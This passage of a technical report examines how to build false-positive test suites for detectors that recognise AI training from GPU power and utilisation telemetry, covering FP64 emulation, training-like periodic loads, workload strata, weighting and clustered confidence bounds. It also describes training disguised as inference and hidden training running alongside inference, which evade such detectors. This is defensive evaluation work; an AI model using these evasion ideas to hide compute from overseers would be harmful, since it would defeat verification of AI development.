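| HPCG on an H100 | SMs have work but wait for memory | Compute-heavy |

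A detector that flagged "tensor-heavy compute" would flag HPL on an H100 but not on a B200, because the two chips handle 64-bit multiplication differently. Tensor cores speed it up on the H100's generation. *Performance and Numerical Aspects of Decompositional Factorizations with FP64 Floating-Point Emulation* (2025) explains that the B200's generation uses ordinary arithmetic units instead.

HPCG's label follows from the definitions, though it looks wrong. An SM counts as active whenever it has work assigned, even if that work is waiting for data, so HPCG would probably exceed the 50% limit of the memory-bound rule. It also does too little arithmetic to keep an H100's 64-bit units busy 20% of the time. The detector would still pass HPCG, but for a reason mostly unrelated to what the program does.

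### Double precision on low-precision units

The TOP500 rules for HPL also forbid emulating 64-bit arithmetic with integer arithmetic. Researchers solving real problems are free to do this, and they have a reason to on newer GPUs. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that Nvidia cut 64-bit speed from about 40 trillion operations a second on the B200 to about 1.3 trillion on the B300, while making the chip faster at AI arithmetic.

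The usual method is named after the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) describes its first version, in which the tensor cores multiply short slices of each number, as in the technique that Domke and colleagues found slow on the V100. According to Świrydowicz and colleagues, full accuracy can take seven or eight 8-bit slices per number. Each slice of one matrix may have to be multiplied by each slice of the other, so one 64-bit multiplication can become several dozen 8-bit ones.

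The second version, from 2025, uses remainders. For example, 13 times 6 can be calculated from the remainders left when both numbers are divided by 9 (4 and 6) and by 10 (3 and 6). The products of each pair, 24 and 18, leave remainders of 6 and 8 after the same divisions. The answer is 78, the only number from 0 to 89 with those two remainders. The program does the same with whole matrices and 15 or 16 divisors, so it needs only one low-precision matrix multiplication per divisor.

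By 2026 emulation was faster than ordinary 64-bit arithmetic for large matrices, as Świrydowicz and colleagues measured with the second version:

| GPU | Ordinary 64-bit speed | Emulated speed | Smallest tested matrix that ran faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD MI355X | 66 | 134 | 4,096 rows |
| Nvidia B200 | 36 | 127 | 4,096 rows |
| Nvidia GB300, which contains B300 GPUs | 1.1 | 74 | 512 rows |

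The speeds are in trillions of operations a second for matrices with 32,768 rows. The first two GPUs used 8-bit integers. Nvidia cut the GB300's integer speed as well, so that GPU used the 8-bit floating-point format (FP8) common in AI.

Emulation no longer requires specialist code. Nvidia added it to cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix arithmetic, in October 2025, and *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes it as accessible to anyone. Matsuoka notes that Nvidia lists the coming Rubin GPU at about 200 trillion operations a second with emulation and 33 trillion without it.

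A chemistry code that switches to FP64 emulation will look more like training. It will use the tensor cores heavily at low precision, and its 64-bit counters will record little activity, so the Kempner rules could move it from "FP64 / HPC compute" to "tensor-heavy compute". It will also need more memory. In the largest test by Świrydowicz and colleagues, the matrices took 37.5 GB and emulation raised the total to about 120 GB.

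Emulation also changes the power draw. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) applies a related method to 32-bit multiplication and reports up to three times the speed with 40% power savings. Its library routine accepts the same calls as the standard one, so users can switch without rewriting their programs. A test suite therefore needs to record the library version and whether emulation is on, and to run programs such as NTChem with it on and off.

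Researchers disagree about how many simulations will change like this. Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN supercomputing centre, argues that FP8 units could do most of the matrix-based work in science, including sparse solvers. His argument rests mainly on a performance model, some of whose constants have yet to be measured, and it has exceptions. With present software, sparse matrix–vector products do better on the ordinary 64-bit units, and three-dimensional Fourier transforms would run 4.9–6.7 times slower than memory allows. Świrydowicz and colleagues expect that emulation will remain unable to handle most 64-bit work. For a suite built now, emulation matters mainly for chemistry, materials and other codes with large dense matrices. If Matsuoka is right, precision will also stop being a reliable clue for climate and fluid codes.

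Codes that can't use emulation may become easier to recognise on the same chips. Matsuoka's example is a simple grid calculation that updates each cell from its six neighbours. The B300's memory could supply enough data for 4 trillion operations a second, but its 64-bit units can do only 1.3 trillion, so they would be busy all the time. The Kempner rules would then label the program "FP64 / HPC compute". A new GPU can therefore lower the false-positive rate for one simulation and raise it for another.

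### The roofline sweep

Arithmetic intensity is another simple clue, and Rahman and Tajdari tested it with their 286 non-training configurations on an H100 NVL. A roofline plot shows a program's speed against its arithmetic intensity. Memory limits the speed at low intensity, and the arithmetic units limit it at high intensity. On this plot, 101 of the configurations fell in the same region as training, so a detector that flagged everything in that region would also flag them.

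| Family | Configurations | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model prefill | 115 | In 32-bit arithmetic, nearly the same intensity as training |
| Inference with convolutional image models | 95 | Entered the training range as the batch size grew |
| Language-model decode | 30 | Stayed limited by memory |
| Inference with vision transformers | 19 | Entered the range with a single image |
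| Models converted to other precisions | 18 | Intensity changed although the task did not |
| Forward passes of an image model | 9 | Kept the forward half of training and dropped the rest |

The resulting 35% is not a false-positive rate, because Rahman and Tajdari chose these configurations as difficult cases and their detector uses many other features. All six families are also AI work, so the figure doesn't cover simulations. Most simulations should fall well below the training range. The grid calculation above, for example, does about half an operation per byte. But multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices of 64-bit numbers takes 2*n*<sup>3</sup> operations on at least 24*n*<sup>2</sup> bytes, or up to *n*/12 operations per byte, which is about 340 when *n* is 4,096. A sweep for scientific codes should therefore concentrate on dense programs such as HPL, Laghos and NTChem, with a range of matrix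 sizes.

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a detector has to track how the readings change over time. The second stage of their detector, which separates training from inference, uses only features such as rhythm and the shape of the curve, not absolute levels of power and memory.

### What a loop of one routine leaves out

The single-kernel loops that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded do little to test those features. A detector could flag the bursts of matrix inversion in LSMS but not a steady loop of it, or the reverse. Sorting has the same problem, because a particle simulation may sort its particles briefly between two longer calculations.

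Communication takes up most of each M-PSDNS step on 64 nodes, but a Fourier transform on one GPU involves no communication between GPUs. Without that communication, a workload's power can swing much less. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, the training cycle changed the GPU's power draw of about 370 watts by only 0.4%, compared with swings of 30% in a synchronised cluster.

A steady loop also does not trigger the A100's power-management rhythm, which Kimpson and colleagues did not see at idle or under constant load. If that rhythm causes false alarms, a test made of steady loops will miss them.

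Single routines are still useful for diagnosis. They take little compute, and testers can vary one factor at a time, such as matrix size or precision, to find what pushes a detector's score over the threshold. Their false-positive rate should be reported separately from the rate for complete programs.

### Loads with the rhythm of training

Kimpson and colleagues tested the opposite case in October 2026, using loads that had the rhythm of training but were not training. They simulated 200 five-minute power traces for each type of load and first built three classifiers to separate training from inference. They described each trace with eight features, including how strongly one frequency stood out, how smoothly that frequency drifted, and how similar successive cycles were. The first classifier added up seven of the features with equal weights. The second was a logistic regression that learned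 weights for all eight. The third was a random forest that used the shape of the waveform, following Rahman and Tajdari.

All three separated the two classes perfectly, so that every training trace scored higher than every inference trace. They still did so when Kimpson and colleagues changed the length of the traces, the range of training rhythms or the meter noise. The researchers then set each threshold to flag 1% of inference traces and tried five other loads without training:

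| Load | How they simulated it | A possible innocent source | Traces flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training step with the update discarded | The same model as real training | Timing a training step | 100% by all rules |
| Gradients only | Training without the deep dip in power | Studying how a model's output depends on its input | 97% by the equal-weight rule, 100% by the others |
| Non-AI kernel loop | Training with half-second ramps between high and low power | A simulation that alternates computing and communication | 100% by all rules |
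| Power-controller cycle | A square wave repeating every 2.5 seconds | The GPU's own power management | 100% by all rules |
| Periodic inference | Inference rising and falling by 50% about every 1.1 seconds | Requests sent in regular batches | 100% by all rules |

Each rule distinguished periodic loads from irregular ones, which was enough to separate the two classes it was built on. Testing only inference would have produced a false-positive rate of 1% and several successful robustness checks.

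For the first load, no other rule could do better. Any rule that reads only the power trace is a function of that trace. If training and another load produce each possible trace with the same probability, the rule must flag both equally often. More generally, let *P* and *Q* be the probability distributions of traces from training and from the other load. Then

recall − FPR ≤ *d*(*P*, *Q*)

where FPR is the false-positive rate on that load and *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any set of traces. With *d* = 0.1, a rule that catches 97% of training must flag at least 87% of the other load. For the discarded update *d* is zero, because its simulated traces come from the same model as training.

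The size of the power swings doesn't help distinguish this load from training, because the meter records only power, which is the number of operations per second multiplied by the energy per operation. Faster sampling doesn't help either, because a fast probe can recognise the optimiser update, but this program does run the update and then discards the result.

The argument is weaker for the other four loads. Their simulated traces differ somewhat from training, such as in the half-second ramps, and none of the rules was fitted to examples of them. A rule fitted to such examples might avoid flagging some of them. But a real program could have any schedule, including one that matches training exactly, and distinguishing it from training would then require other evidence, such as memory use or counters for 64-bit arithmetic.

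These percentages are also not error rates for real facilities. Kimpson and colleagues built the loads to have a strong rhythm, and the kernel loop is their training model with smoother edges, so the high figures are unsurprising. Each trace contains one load with no other jobs behind the meter. The training model uses published measurements, but nobody has been able to check it numerically against facility recordings, because those are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference model themselves and haven't compared it with measured traces. Real inference may be more regular than this model, in which case even the perfect separation would not hold.

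The controller result probably overstates the problem for a large cluster. In the simulation, the controller's swing is about as large as the drop in power during training. The controllers of separate GPUs should not be synchronised, so across 10,000 GPUs their combined rhythm would be about 100 times weaker, relative to that of synchronised training, than on a single GPU. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could keep a list of the rhythms that each facility's hardware produces, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. Making the list would require access to the facility.

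A suite could repeat the experiment on real hardware with a program that multiplies matrices for a set time and then runs an all-reduce across many GPUs. The builder could vary the cycle length and the share of each cycle spent computing to map where the detector starts to raise false alarms. The builder would then record real simulations on the same machine and see where they fall on the map, starting with the LAMMPS explosive simulation, whose steps take about a second.

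## Choosing and weighting the mix

A builder who tried to run every program described so far, with every input and on every size of machine, would run out of GPU time long before finishing. The suite has to be a sample, so the builder must decide which programs go in and how much each one counts towards the overall rate. One workable order is:

1. List the strata, which are groups of similar negative workloads that each get their own false-positive rate.
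2. Run several candidate programs for each stratum and compute the features that the detector uses.
3. Compare the candidates with each other, with training runs and with real jobs, to find duplicates and gaps.
4. Choose inputs and machine sizes for the programs that remain.
5. Give each stratum a weight, and publish the weights along with the separate rates.

Recording a workload and weighting it are separate decisions. A builder can record a thousand windows of a rare chemistry code, enough to measure its false-positive rate properly, and still give it a weight of 1% in the mix.

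### Drawing up the strata

A stratum should be narrow enough that the detector treats its members alike, and wide enough to hold several applications. Fields of science don't work well for this, because two materials codes can load a GPU in completely different ways. The type of computation is a better starting point:

| Stratum | Main load on the hardware | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model prefill | Dense arithmetic | A server that only processes prompts |
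| Language-model decode | Memory traffic | A chatbot writing its answers |
| Other AI inference | Depends on model and batch size | Image generation |
| Grid-based simulation | Memory traffic, exchanges between neighbouring chips | ICON |
| Particle simulation | Short bursts of arithmetic, irregular memory access | LAMMPS |
| Simulation with Fourier transforms | Large exchanges among many chips | M-PSDNS |
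| Codes with large dense matrices | Matrix multiplication | NTChem |
| Simulation using a trained model | A mixture of simulation and inference | A fluid code with one step replaced by a network |
| Graph analytics | Irregular memory access | PageRank, which ranks web pages by their links |
| Rendering, mining and data processing | Varies | Blender |
| Idle time, start-up and file output | Little GPU activity | Writing a checkpoint |

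Prefill and decode need separate rows in the table because a detector can flag one and not the other. The table should also include graph analytics, which is easy to forget, and none of the detector studies lists a graph program among its negatives. Workloads built to imitate training need separate results outside the table, since nobody knows how common they are in real use.

The builder should define the strata using trial runs and then measure the error rates on new runs. Otherwise the builder would be tempted to merge a stratum where the detector does badly into a larger one where it does well.

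### Measuring how similar two programs are

The clearest published method for comparing GPU workloads comes from *Minos*, by Jain and colleagues. To save power, they wanted to choose a clock-speed limit for a new program without testing it at every speed, so they looked up the most similar program they had already measured. Their 18 workloads cover simulation, graph analytics, machine learning and mixtures of these. For the power comparison, they ran programs on AMD MI300X GPUs and measured power every one or two milliseconds.

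They turn each power trace into a short list of numbers, or vector:

1. Discard every reading below half of the GPU's rated power.
2. Divide the remaining readings by the rated power, so that 1.2 means 20% above it.
3. Sort the results into bins 0.1 wide, from 0.5 to 2.0.
4. Record the share of readings in each of the 15 bins.

The distance between two vectors *u* and *v* is then the cosine distance,

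*d*(*u*, *v*) = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

where *u* · *v* multiplies the two vectors bin by bin and adds up the products, and |*u*| is the length of *u*. Take an invented case with three bins. A program with shares of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) is only 0.02 away from one with (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), but 0.67 away from one with (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

Hierarchical clustering then builds a tree by starting with each workload in its own group and repeatedly merging the two most similar groups. Jain and colleagues cut the tree at a distance of 0.72, which left three groups that they call low-spike, mixed and high-spike. A spike is a reading above the rated power.

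Simulations ended up in the same groups as machine learning. The high-spike group contains language-model inference and the image generator Stable Diffusion, as well as LAMMPS, LSMS and a large run of the fluid-dynamics proxy LULESH. The researchers list training of the language model Llama 2 as mixed, along with a smaller LULESH run. They describe one training run of the image classifier ResNet-50 as high-spike, like LAMMPS, though those two are the furthest apart in that group.

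When Jain and colleagues added inference with a new language model, Qwen1.5-MoE, its nearest neighbour by power was the particle-physics code MILC, at a distance of 0.01. Its nearest neighbour by utilisation of the arithmetic units and memory was DeePMD, which combines molecular simulation with machine learning. Because similarity depends on what is measured, a suite builder should compare workloads using the features of the detector under test.

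These groups don't show that a detector would mistake LAMMPS for training. The vectors don't record the order of the readings, so they don't capture rhythm, which several detectors rely on. They also leave out idle time. LSMS keeps the GPU close to idle for much of a run, and step 1 discards all of those readings.

That may be part of why LSMS is hard to place. Jain and colleagues list it as mixed in their table of workloads but discuss it as high-spike in the text, because its highest readings match those of the high-spike programs even though half of its readings are below the rated power. They ran LSMS with only one input, so the two labels can't refer to runs with different inputs. A builder should work from the distances themselves, because a small change in the cut can move a program near a boundary into another group.

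### Finding duplicates and gaps

Two programs are duplicates for a given detector if their features and score distributions are similar. The builder can then drop one, or keep both and split the weight between them. Keeping both makes sense if their scores are near the decision threshold, where a small difference in features changes the classification.

A suite has a gap where a real workload has no close neighbour in it. Jain and colleagues looked for gaps by holding out each of 11 workloads in turn and predicting its power spikes from those of its nearest neighbour. The error averaged 4% and was larger when the neighbour was farther away. They conclude that the collection needs more workloads in any region where this distance exceeds 0.1.

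The 0.1 figure applies to their vectors and prediction task, so a detector suite needs its own limit, which the same experiment can supply. The builder holds out a program, predicts its false-positive rate from that of its nearest neighbour, and notes the distance at which these predictions stop being useful. If a real job is further than that from every program in the suite, the suite has a gap. Finding these gaps requires telemetry from real jobs, recorded in the same way as the detector's own data.

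The builder should also measure how far each candidate is from the training recordings. The closest negatives are the most likely to cause false flags, so their share of recording time should be larger than their share of real use. The weights can correct for the difference afterwards.

### Inputs and machine sizes

LULESH moved from the mixed group to the high-spike group when Jain and colleagues raised its problem size from 300 to 500, while LAMMPS stayed in the high-spike group at both sizes they tried. A test case therefore has to specify the input as well as the code, and a second input has to be measured to know whether it adds anything.

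MILC changed in a similar way. On a tiny grid, it left most of the GPU's arithmetic units idle and drew little power. On a larger one, it used arithmetic and memory more evenly and moved to the mixed group. The small inputs supplied for checking that a program works could therefore make a detector look better than it is.

The choice of software also matters. When two versions of PageRank were run on the same data, one mostly kept the arithmetic units busy, while the other mostly waited for memory. Both drew little power, so a power meter might not distinguish them, but a detector that reads utilisation counters could.

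The best guide to machine sizes is a record of real jobs. *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) covers 118,276 jobs from July 2024 on the Perlmutter supercomputer. Each node has four GPUs, and a node-hour is one node used for one hour.

| Nodes per job | Share of jobs | Share of node-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.1% | 17.8% |
| 2–4 | 13.3% | 21.4% |
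| 5–16 | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| 17–64 | 1.9% | 21.6% |
| 65–128 | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| More than 128 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

Tests on a single node would cover four fifths of these jobs but less than a fifth of the computing. Running each main code on 1, 4, 16 and 64 nodes would cover most of the rest. Similarly, jobs of up to an hour made up 78% of the total but used only 12% of the node-hours, so a suite of short benchmark runs leaves out the longer jobs that use most of the machine's time.

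### Three ways to weight the strata

As before, the overall rate is the sum over strata of weight times rate, Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub> FPR<sub>*k*</sub>, and the weights add up to 1. If the builder simply pools all the windows, each weight is that stratum's share of the recordings, which often reflects little more than which programs were easy to run. The builder can instead choose the weights deliberately. Here are two invented detectors tested on the same four strata:

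| | Share of real use | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI inference | 60% | 1% | 3% |
| Grid-based simulation | 20% | 2% | 3% |
| Particle simulation | 15% | 2% | 3% |
| Codes with large dense matrices | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| **Equal weights** | | 8.8% | 3.5% |
| **Weights from real use** | | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| **Worst stratum alone** | | 30% | 5% |

Detector A looks slightly better when the weights come from real use, and much worse by the other two measures.

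Equal weights are the easiest to apply because they need no usage data, and they keep a common workload from masking results on the others. Gargiulo and Kulp similarly report a macro-F1, which weights their three classes equally. But the result depends on how the builder divides the workloads into strata. If the last stratum in the example were split into chemistry and materials, and detector A flagged 30% of each, its overall rate would rise from 8.8% to 13% with no change in the detector.

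Weights based on a real machine's production workload give the best estimate of how many innocent windows the detector would flag on that machine. A regulator needs that estimate to plan how many inspectors to hire, but it applies only to one facility over one period. The overall rate can also hide frequent false positives on a small research group's work. Detector A, for example, flags nearly a third of the dense-matrix windows but has an overall false-positive rate of 2.8%.

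The worst stratum's false-positive rate sets an upper bound for any mix of the same strata, which the two averages can't do. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so a detector with a worst rate of 5% would flag at most 5% of any such mix. Reporting the worst rate is the safest choice when the mix is unknown or expected to change. It is also the harshest, because one rare program can decide the result. A stratum with only a few runs may also have a high rate by chance.

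The three measures suit different decisions, and readers can calculate all of them if a suite publishes every stratum's rate. A limit on the worst stratum's rate is the better rule for deciding whether a detector is acceptable at all, because the average can be low even when one chemistry group's jobs set off false alarms every week.

### What production records offer

Nobody has published a table that breaks down GPU workloads by application and separates training from the rest. Perlmutter's records come closest to what a suite builder needs and supply some of the weights.

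A builder first has to choose whether to weight workloads by jobs or by node-hours. A detector that gives one verdict per job produces false flags in proportion to the number of jobs, while one that gives a verdict every 30 seconds on every node produces them in proportion to node-hours. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of single-node work and 5% of multi-node work. With the shares that Sencan and colleagues report, its overall false-positive rate is 1.8% if weighted by jobs and 4.3% if weighted by node-hours.

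Machine learning's share of a workload also depends on whether it is measured in jobs or GPU-hours. Cankur, in *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications*, identified machine-learning jobs run on Perlmutter in late 2023 by searching their launch commands for 18 keywords, such as "pytorch" and "training". These made up 2.62% of jobs but about 14% of GPU-hours, calculated from the GPU-hours in the same comparison.

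Cankur warns that the keywords can miss machine-learning jobs and catch others by mistake. The job counts in the comparison also add up to only 9,652, including 253 machine-learning jobs, while the full dataset has 345,154 jobs. The keywords include both "training" and "inference" without separating them, so a builder can't tell how much of the 14% belongs among the negatives.

The same comparison gives a rough weight for one difficult group, simulations that keep their GPUs busy. Jobs with an average utilisation of 70% or more account for about 8% of the GPU-hours outside machine learning. If a detector flagged all of those jobs and nothing else, its false-positive rate on non-machine-learning work, measured in GPU-hours, would be about 8%.

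Later records describe behaviour in more detail. In March 2025, Cankur and colleagues found that 44% of jobs on Perlmutter used only the 64-bit arithmetic units and 6% used only the 32-bit ones. In 81% of jobs, memory speed was the main limit. A builder could record the same counters for each program in the suite, assign the program to the matching group, and weight the groups by these shares, without knowing which applications ran on Perlmutter. This assumes that the detector treats all programs in a group alike, which is doubtful for a group as large as the 64-bit one.

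The researchers also removed some jobs that a detector would have to classify. Cankur and colleagues dropped jobs with an average utilisation below 1%, so their data can't be used to set a weight for idle GPUs. Sencan and colleagues kept only jobs from the machine's regular queue. They found that 14% of those jobs, accounting for just 3% of the node-hours, never used their GPUs.

Records from other supercomputers add little. The Summit records that Karimi and colleagues studied include each job's field of science, which Perlmutter's do not, but Summit used GPUs from 2017. All of these supercomputers, including Perlmutter, are research machines. A company that serves a chatbot would have nearly all its negatives in the two language-model strata, so it would learn very little about its own false-positive rate from weights based on Perlmutter.

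### A pass that depended on the mix

The weighting decided the result of a test Kimpson ran in November 2026. Kimpson converted all 1,610 of Gargiulo and Kulp's current recordings to a lower sampling rate and used them to fit two random forests. One used only the 930 ordinary recordings. The other, which Kimpson calls hardened, also used 680 recordings of training that Gargiulo and Kulp had disguised as inference. Kimpson then applied both forests to the decode, prefill and training recordings from Kimpson's own study, which were made on the same type of GPU. To pass, a forest had to flag at least 80% of ordinary training and no more than 20% of declared inference.

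Both forests flagged all the ordinary training. These are the results for inference, with the last two rows worked out from Kimpson's figures:

| | Windows | Hardened forest | Ordinary forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decode | 850 | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill | 170 | 100% | 2.4% |
| Pooled | 1,020 | 16.7% | 0.4% |
| Equal weights | | 50% | 1.2% |
| Worst stratum | | 100% | 2.4% |

The hardened forest passed with a pooled rate of 16.7%, although it classified every prefill window as training. The pooled rate is prefill's share of the recorded windows, 170 out of 1,020. Kimpson made six runs of about equal length, five of decode and one of prefill. With a second prefill run, the rate would have been 29% and the forest would have failed. It would also have failed under either of the other weightings.

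Many real servers would exceed the 20% limit. Some operators process prompts on separate GPUs, and the forest might flag everything on those GPUs. All 170 prefill windows come from a single run of one small model, so the rate for prefill in general could be lower than 100%. But an inspector who looked only at the pooled figure would not know there was a problem to investigate.

Choosing the ordinary forest instead can mean missing training that runs alongside inference. Kimpson also recorded three runs in which training and inference shared the GPU, as they might if an operator were hiding the training. The hardened forest caught all three, but the ordinary one missed the run in which neither program was slowed down to control its share of the GPU. The hardened forest was trained to catch such cases on disguised examples that contain long stretches of forward passes, which probably explains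 why it also flags prefill. A suite needs a separate prefill stratum to measure these false positives.

### What a pooled rate of 3.06% allows

The same arithmetic shows how little a pooled rate can reveal about a small stratum. Every term in the weighted sum is zero or more, so no single term can be larger than the total. This gives an upper bound for each stratum:

FPR<sub>*k*</sub> ≤ FPR / *w*<sub>*k*</sub>

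The earlier figure of up to 25% for scientific computing in the corpus of Rahman and Tajdari comes from this formula. It is the pooled 3.06% divided by a weight of 65 / 537, if every run supplies the same number of windows. The other categories have bounds too:

| Negative workload | Runs | Weight | Highest possible rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI inference of all kinds | 352 | 65.5% | 4.7% |
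| Scientific computing | 65 | 12.1% | 25% |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 | 6.7% | 46% |
| Rendering and video processing | 36 | 6.7% | 46% |
| Idle GPU | 34 | 6.3% | 48% |
| Miscellaneous | 14 | 2.6% | 100% |

Each figure in the table is an upper bound that assumes all the false flags fell on that row, so at most one can be the actual rate. The bounds still show that the published rate rules out a high error rate for inference as a whole, but it rules out very little for scientific computing.

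Even the 25% bound assumes that a scientific run supplied as many windows as other negative runs. Rahman and Tajdari cut 26,496 windows from 1,396 runs, an average of 19 each, but they don't say how many came from each category. If a scientific run supplied half as many as other negative runs, the bound would rise to about 48%. If it supplied twice as many, the bound would fall to about 14%.

The false flags may come from more than one row. The corpus includes training that Rahman and Tajdari disguised as other work, and a forest fitted to such examples may flag genuine work of the kind they imitate, as Kimpson's hardened forest did. Some of the disguises imitate Fourier transforms, which are among the scientific runs, while others imitate mining or mix training with inference. The researchers could use their existing results to count the false flags in each of the six rows, which would show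 where they come from.

On a machine like Perlmutter, the detector's false-positive rate would depend heavily on which workloads it had wrongly flagged. By Cankur's labels, about 86% of the GPU-hours there went to jobs other than machine learning. Assuming nearly all of those hours went to scientific computing, the rate with Perlmutter's mix would be at least 22% if all the false flags had fallen on the 65 scientific runs, and close to zero if they had all fallen on mining.

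## Estimating the rate and its uncertainty

The pooled rate of 3.06%, which the bounds in the previous section treated as exact, is an estimate from one set of recordings. Other programs would have given a different figure. The uncertainty in the estimate depends much more on the number of programs in the test than on the number of windows.

Telemetry data are nested, with windows grouped into runs, runs into applications, and applications into strata. Two windows from one run share the program, input, GPU and day, so a detector that flags one will often flag the other. Two runs of one application have less in common, and two different applications have even less.

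A false-positive rate needs a stated unit. If each run has 100 windows, a detector that flags 1% of windows might flag one window in every run, or every window in one run out of a hundred. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from a safety test of Anthropic's language model Claude 2. The model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses per prompt. They did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response. Similarly, if a detector study reports flagged windows but not flagged runs, readers cannot calculate the rate per run.

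### What a cluster of windows is worth

Statisticians correct for nesting with the design effect,

DEFF = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the average number of observations in a cluster and *ρ*, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike they are. If the cluster is an application, *ρ* is 0 when its windows are no more alike than windows from different applications, and 1 when they always get the same verdict. Dividing the number of windows by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent windows that would give an equally precise estimate.

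A hypothetical suite has 12 applications with 20 runs each and 30 windows per run, for a total of 7,200 windows. The detector flags 36% of the windows from one application and none from the other eleven, so the pooled rate is 3%. For yes-or-no verdicts, *ρ* is roughly the share of the variance that lies between applications, here 0.0099 / 0.0291 = 0.34. With 600 windows per application, the design effect is about 205, so the 7,200 windows estimate the rate about as precisely as 35 independent windows would.

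Even a tiny correlation matters in large clusters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates design effects for comparisons between language models on MMLU-Pro, a test with about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. The median correlation was 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. The design effect was 31.5 for one pair of models whose difference in score came mainly from a few subjects. Windows from a program that repeats the same time step are probably much more alike than exam questions on the same subject.

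The margin of error needs the same correction. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents break EU law, has 600 requests that its developers derived from 60 originals. Its standard error is the square root of

SE² = SE<sub>0</sub>² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s̄*)(*s<sub>j</sub>* − *s̄*)

where SE<sub>0</sub> is the ordinary standard error for *n* independent observations, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different observations in the same cluster. For a detector, *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if it flags window *i* and 0 otherwise, and *s̄* is the overall rate. In the invented suite, the ordinary standard error is 0.2 percentage points and the clustered one is 2.9. The 95% interval goes from 2.6–3.4% to somewhere between −2.6% and 8.6%.

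A negative rate is impossible, so the formula is clearly unreliable with so few clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on clustered tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size. A simpler option with a dozen applications is to count those with any flags. Only 1 of the 12 had any, and the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for 1 in 12 runs from 0.2% to 38%.

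Recording more applications helps far more than recording longer runs. With *A* applications, *R* runs of each and *W* windows per run, the variance of the average rate is

*σ*<sub>A</sub>²/*A* + *σ*<sub>R</sub>²/(*AR*) + *σ*<sub>W</sub>²/(*ARW*)

where the three *σ* are the standard deviations between applications, between runs of one application, and between windows of one run. Suppose these are 10, 5 and 20 percentage points. The suite above then has a standard error of 2.9 points, and recording ten times as many windows per run leaves it at 2.9. Using 24 applications with 10 runs each takes the same recording time as the original suite and lowers it to 2.1. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about leaderboards for AI agents, which do not always become more reliable with more tasks.

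### When the detector flags nothing

With no flags at all, every *s<sub>i</sub>* equals *s̄* and the formula gives a margin of error of zero. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be and still produce no flags. If *n* independent observations each have a probability *p* of being false positives, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

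*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Here is the bound if the detector passes the whole invented suite:

| What counts as one observation | Number | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A window | 7,200 | 0.04% |
| A run | 240 | 1.2% |
| An application | 12 | 22% |

The first row is correct if every window has the same small chance of a false flag regardless of application, whereas the last row is correct if the detector flags either all of an application's windows or none of them. If it would flag 22% of all applications, a random sample of 12 still has a 5% chance of including none of those.

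The 22% is also a safe upper bound on the average rate per window. If the detector flags a share *q* of an application's windows, the chance that it flags none of 600 windows is at most the chance that it doesn't flag one of them, which is 1 − *q*. The chance that it flags no windows in 12 random applications is therefore at most (1 − FPR)<sup>12</sup>, where FPR is the average of *q* over all applications. This holds regardless of how the windows are correlated.

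A builder who knows *ρ* can get a tighter bound from a beta-binomial model, in which each application has its own false-positive rate and these rates follow a beta distribution. For the same clean suite:

| Correlation *ρ* within an application | Design effect | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 61 | 0.65% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 3.6% |
| 0.9 | 540 | 14% |
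| 1 | 600 | 22% |

Kaur advises against skipping the model and putting the effective sample size into the simple formula, because the formula requires a whole number of independent trials and the effective sample size is only an approximation based on variance. With *ρ* = 0.1, this shortcut gives a bound of 2.5%, nearly four times the model's.

A clean result provides no estimate of *ρ*, because all the verdicts are the same. A builder could lower the threshold until some flags appear and estimate *ρ* there, but *ρ* may differ at the threshold in use. Without good evidence about *ρ*, 22% is the figure to report.

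To lower that figure, the builder needs more applications:

| Upper bound wanted | Applications needed if none is flagged | If one is flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Even the survey by Herten and colleagues, with its 180 or so benchmarks, would not supply 299 applications.

The suites in use are far smaller. Rahman and Tajdari's 65 scientific runs come from about a dozen programs at most, so even if their detector had correctly cleared all 65, the upper confidence bound on the false-positive rate for a new scientific program would be about 22%. Gargiulo and Kulp's 250 recordings cover only 25 non-AI labels, so the bound would be 11% even with no false positives.

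Reporting each stratum separately increases the uncertainty. A stratum with three applications and no flags has an upper bound of 63% on its false-positive rate. Bounding the worst stratum's rate also requires bounds that hold for all strata at once. Even with 132 applications, 12 in each of 11 strata, this requirement raises the bound for a stratum with no flags from 22% to about 36%.

### Which population the bound describes

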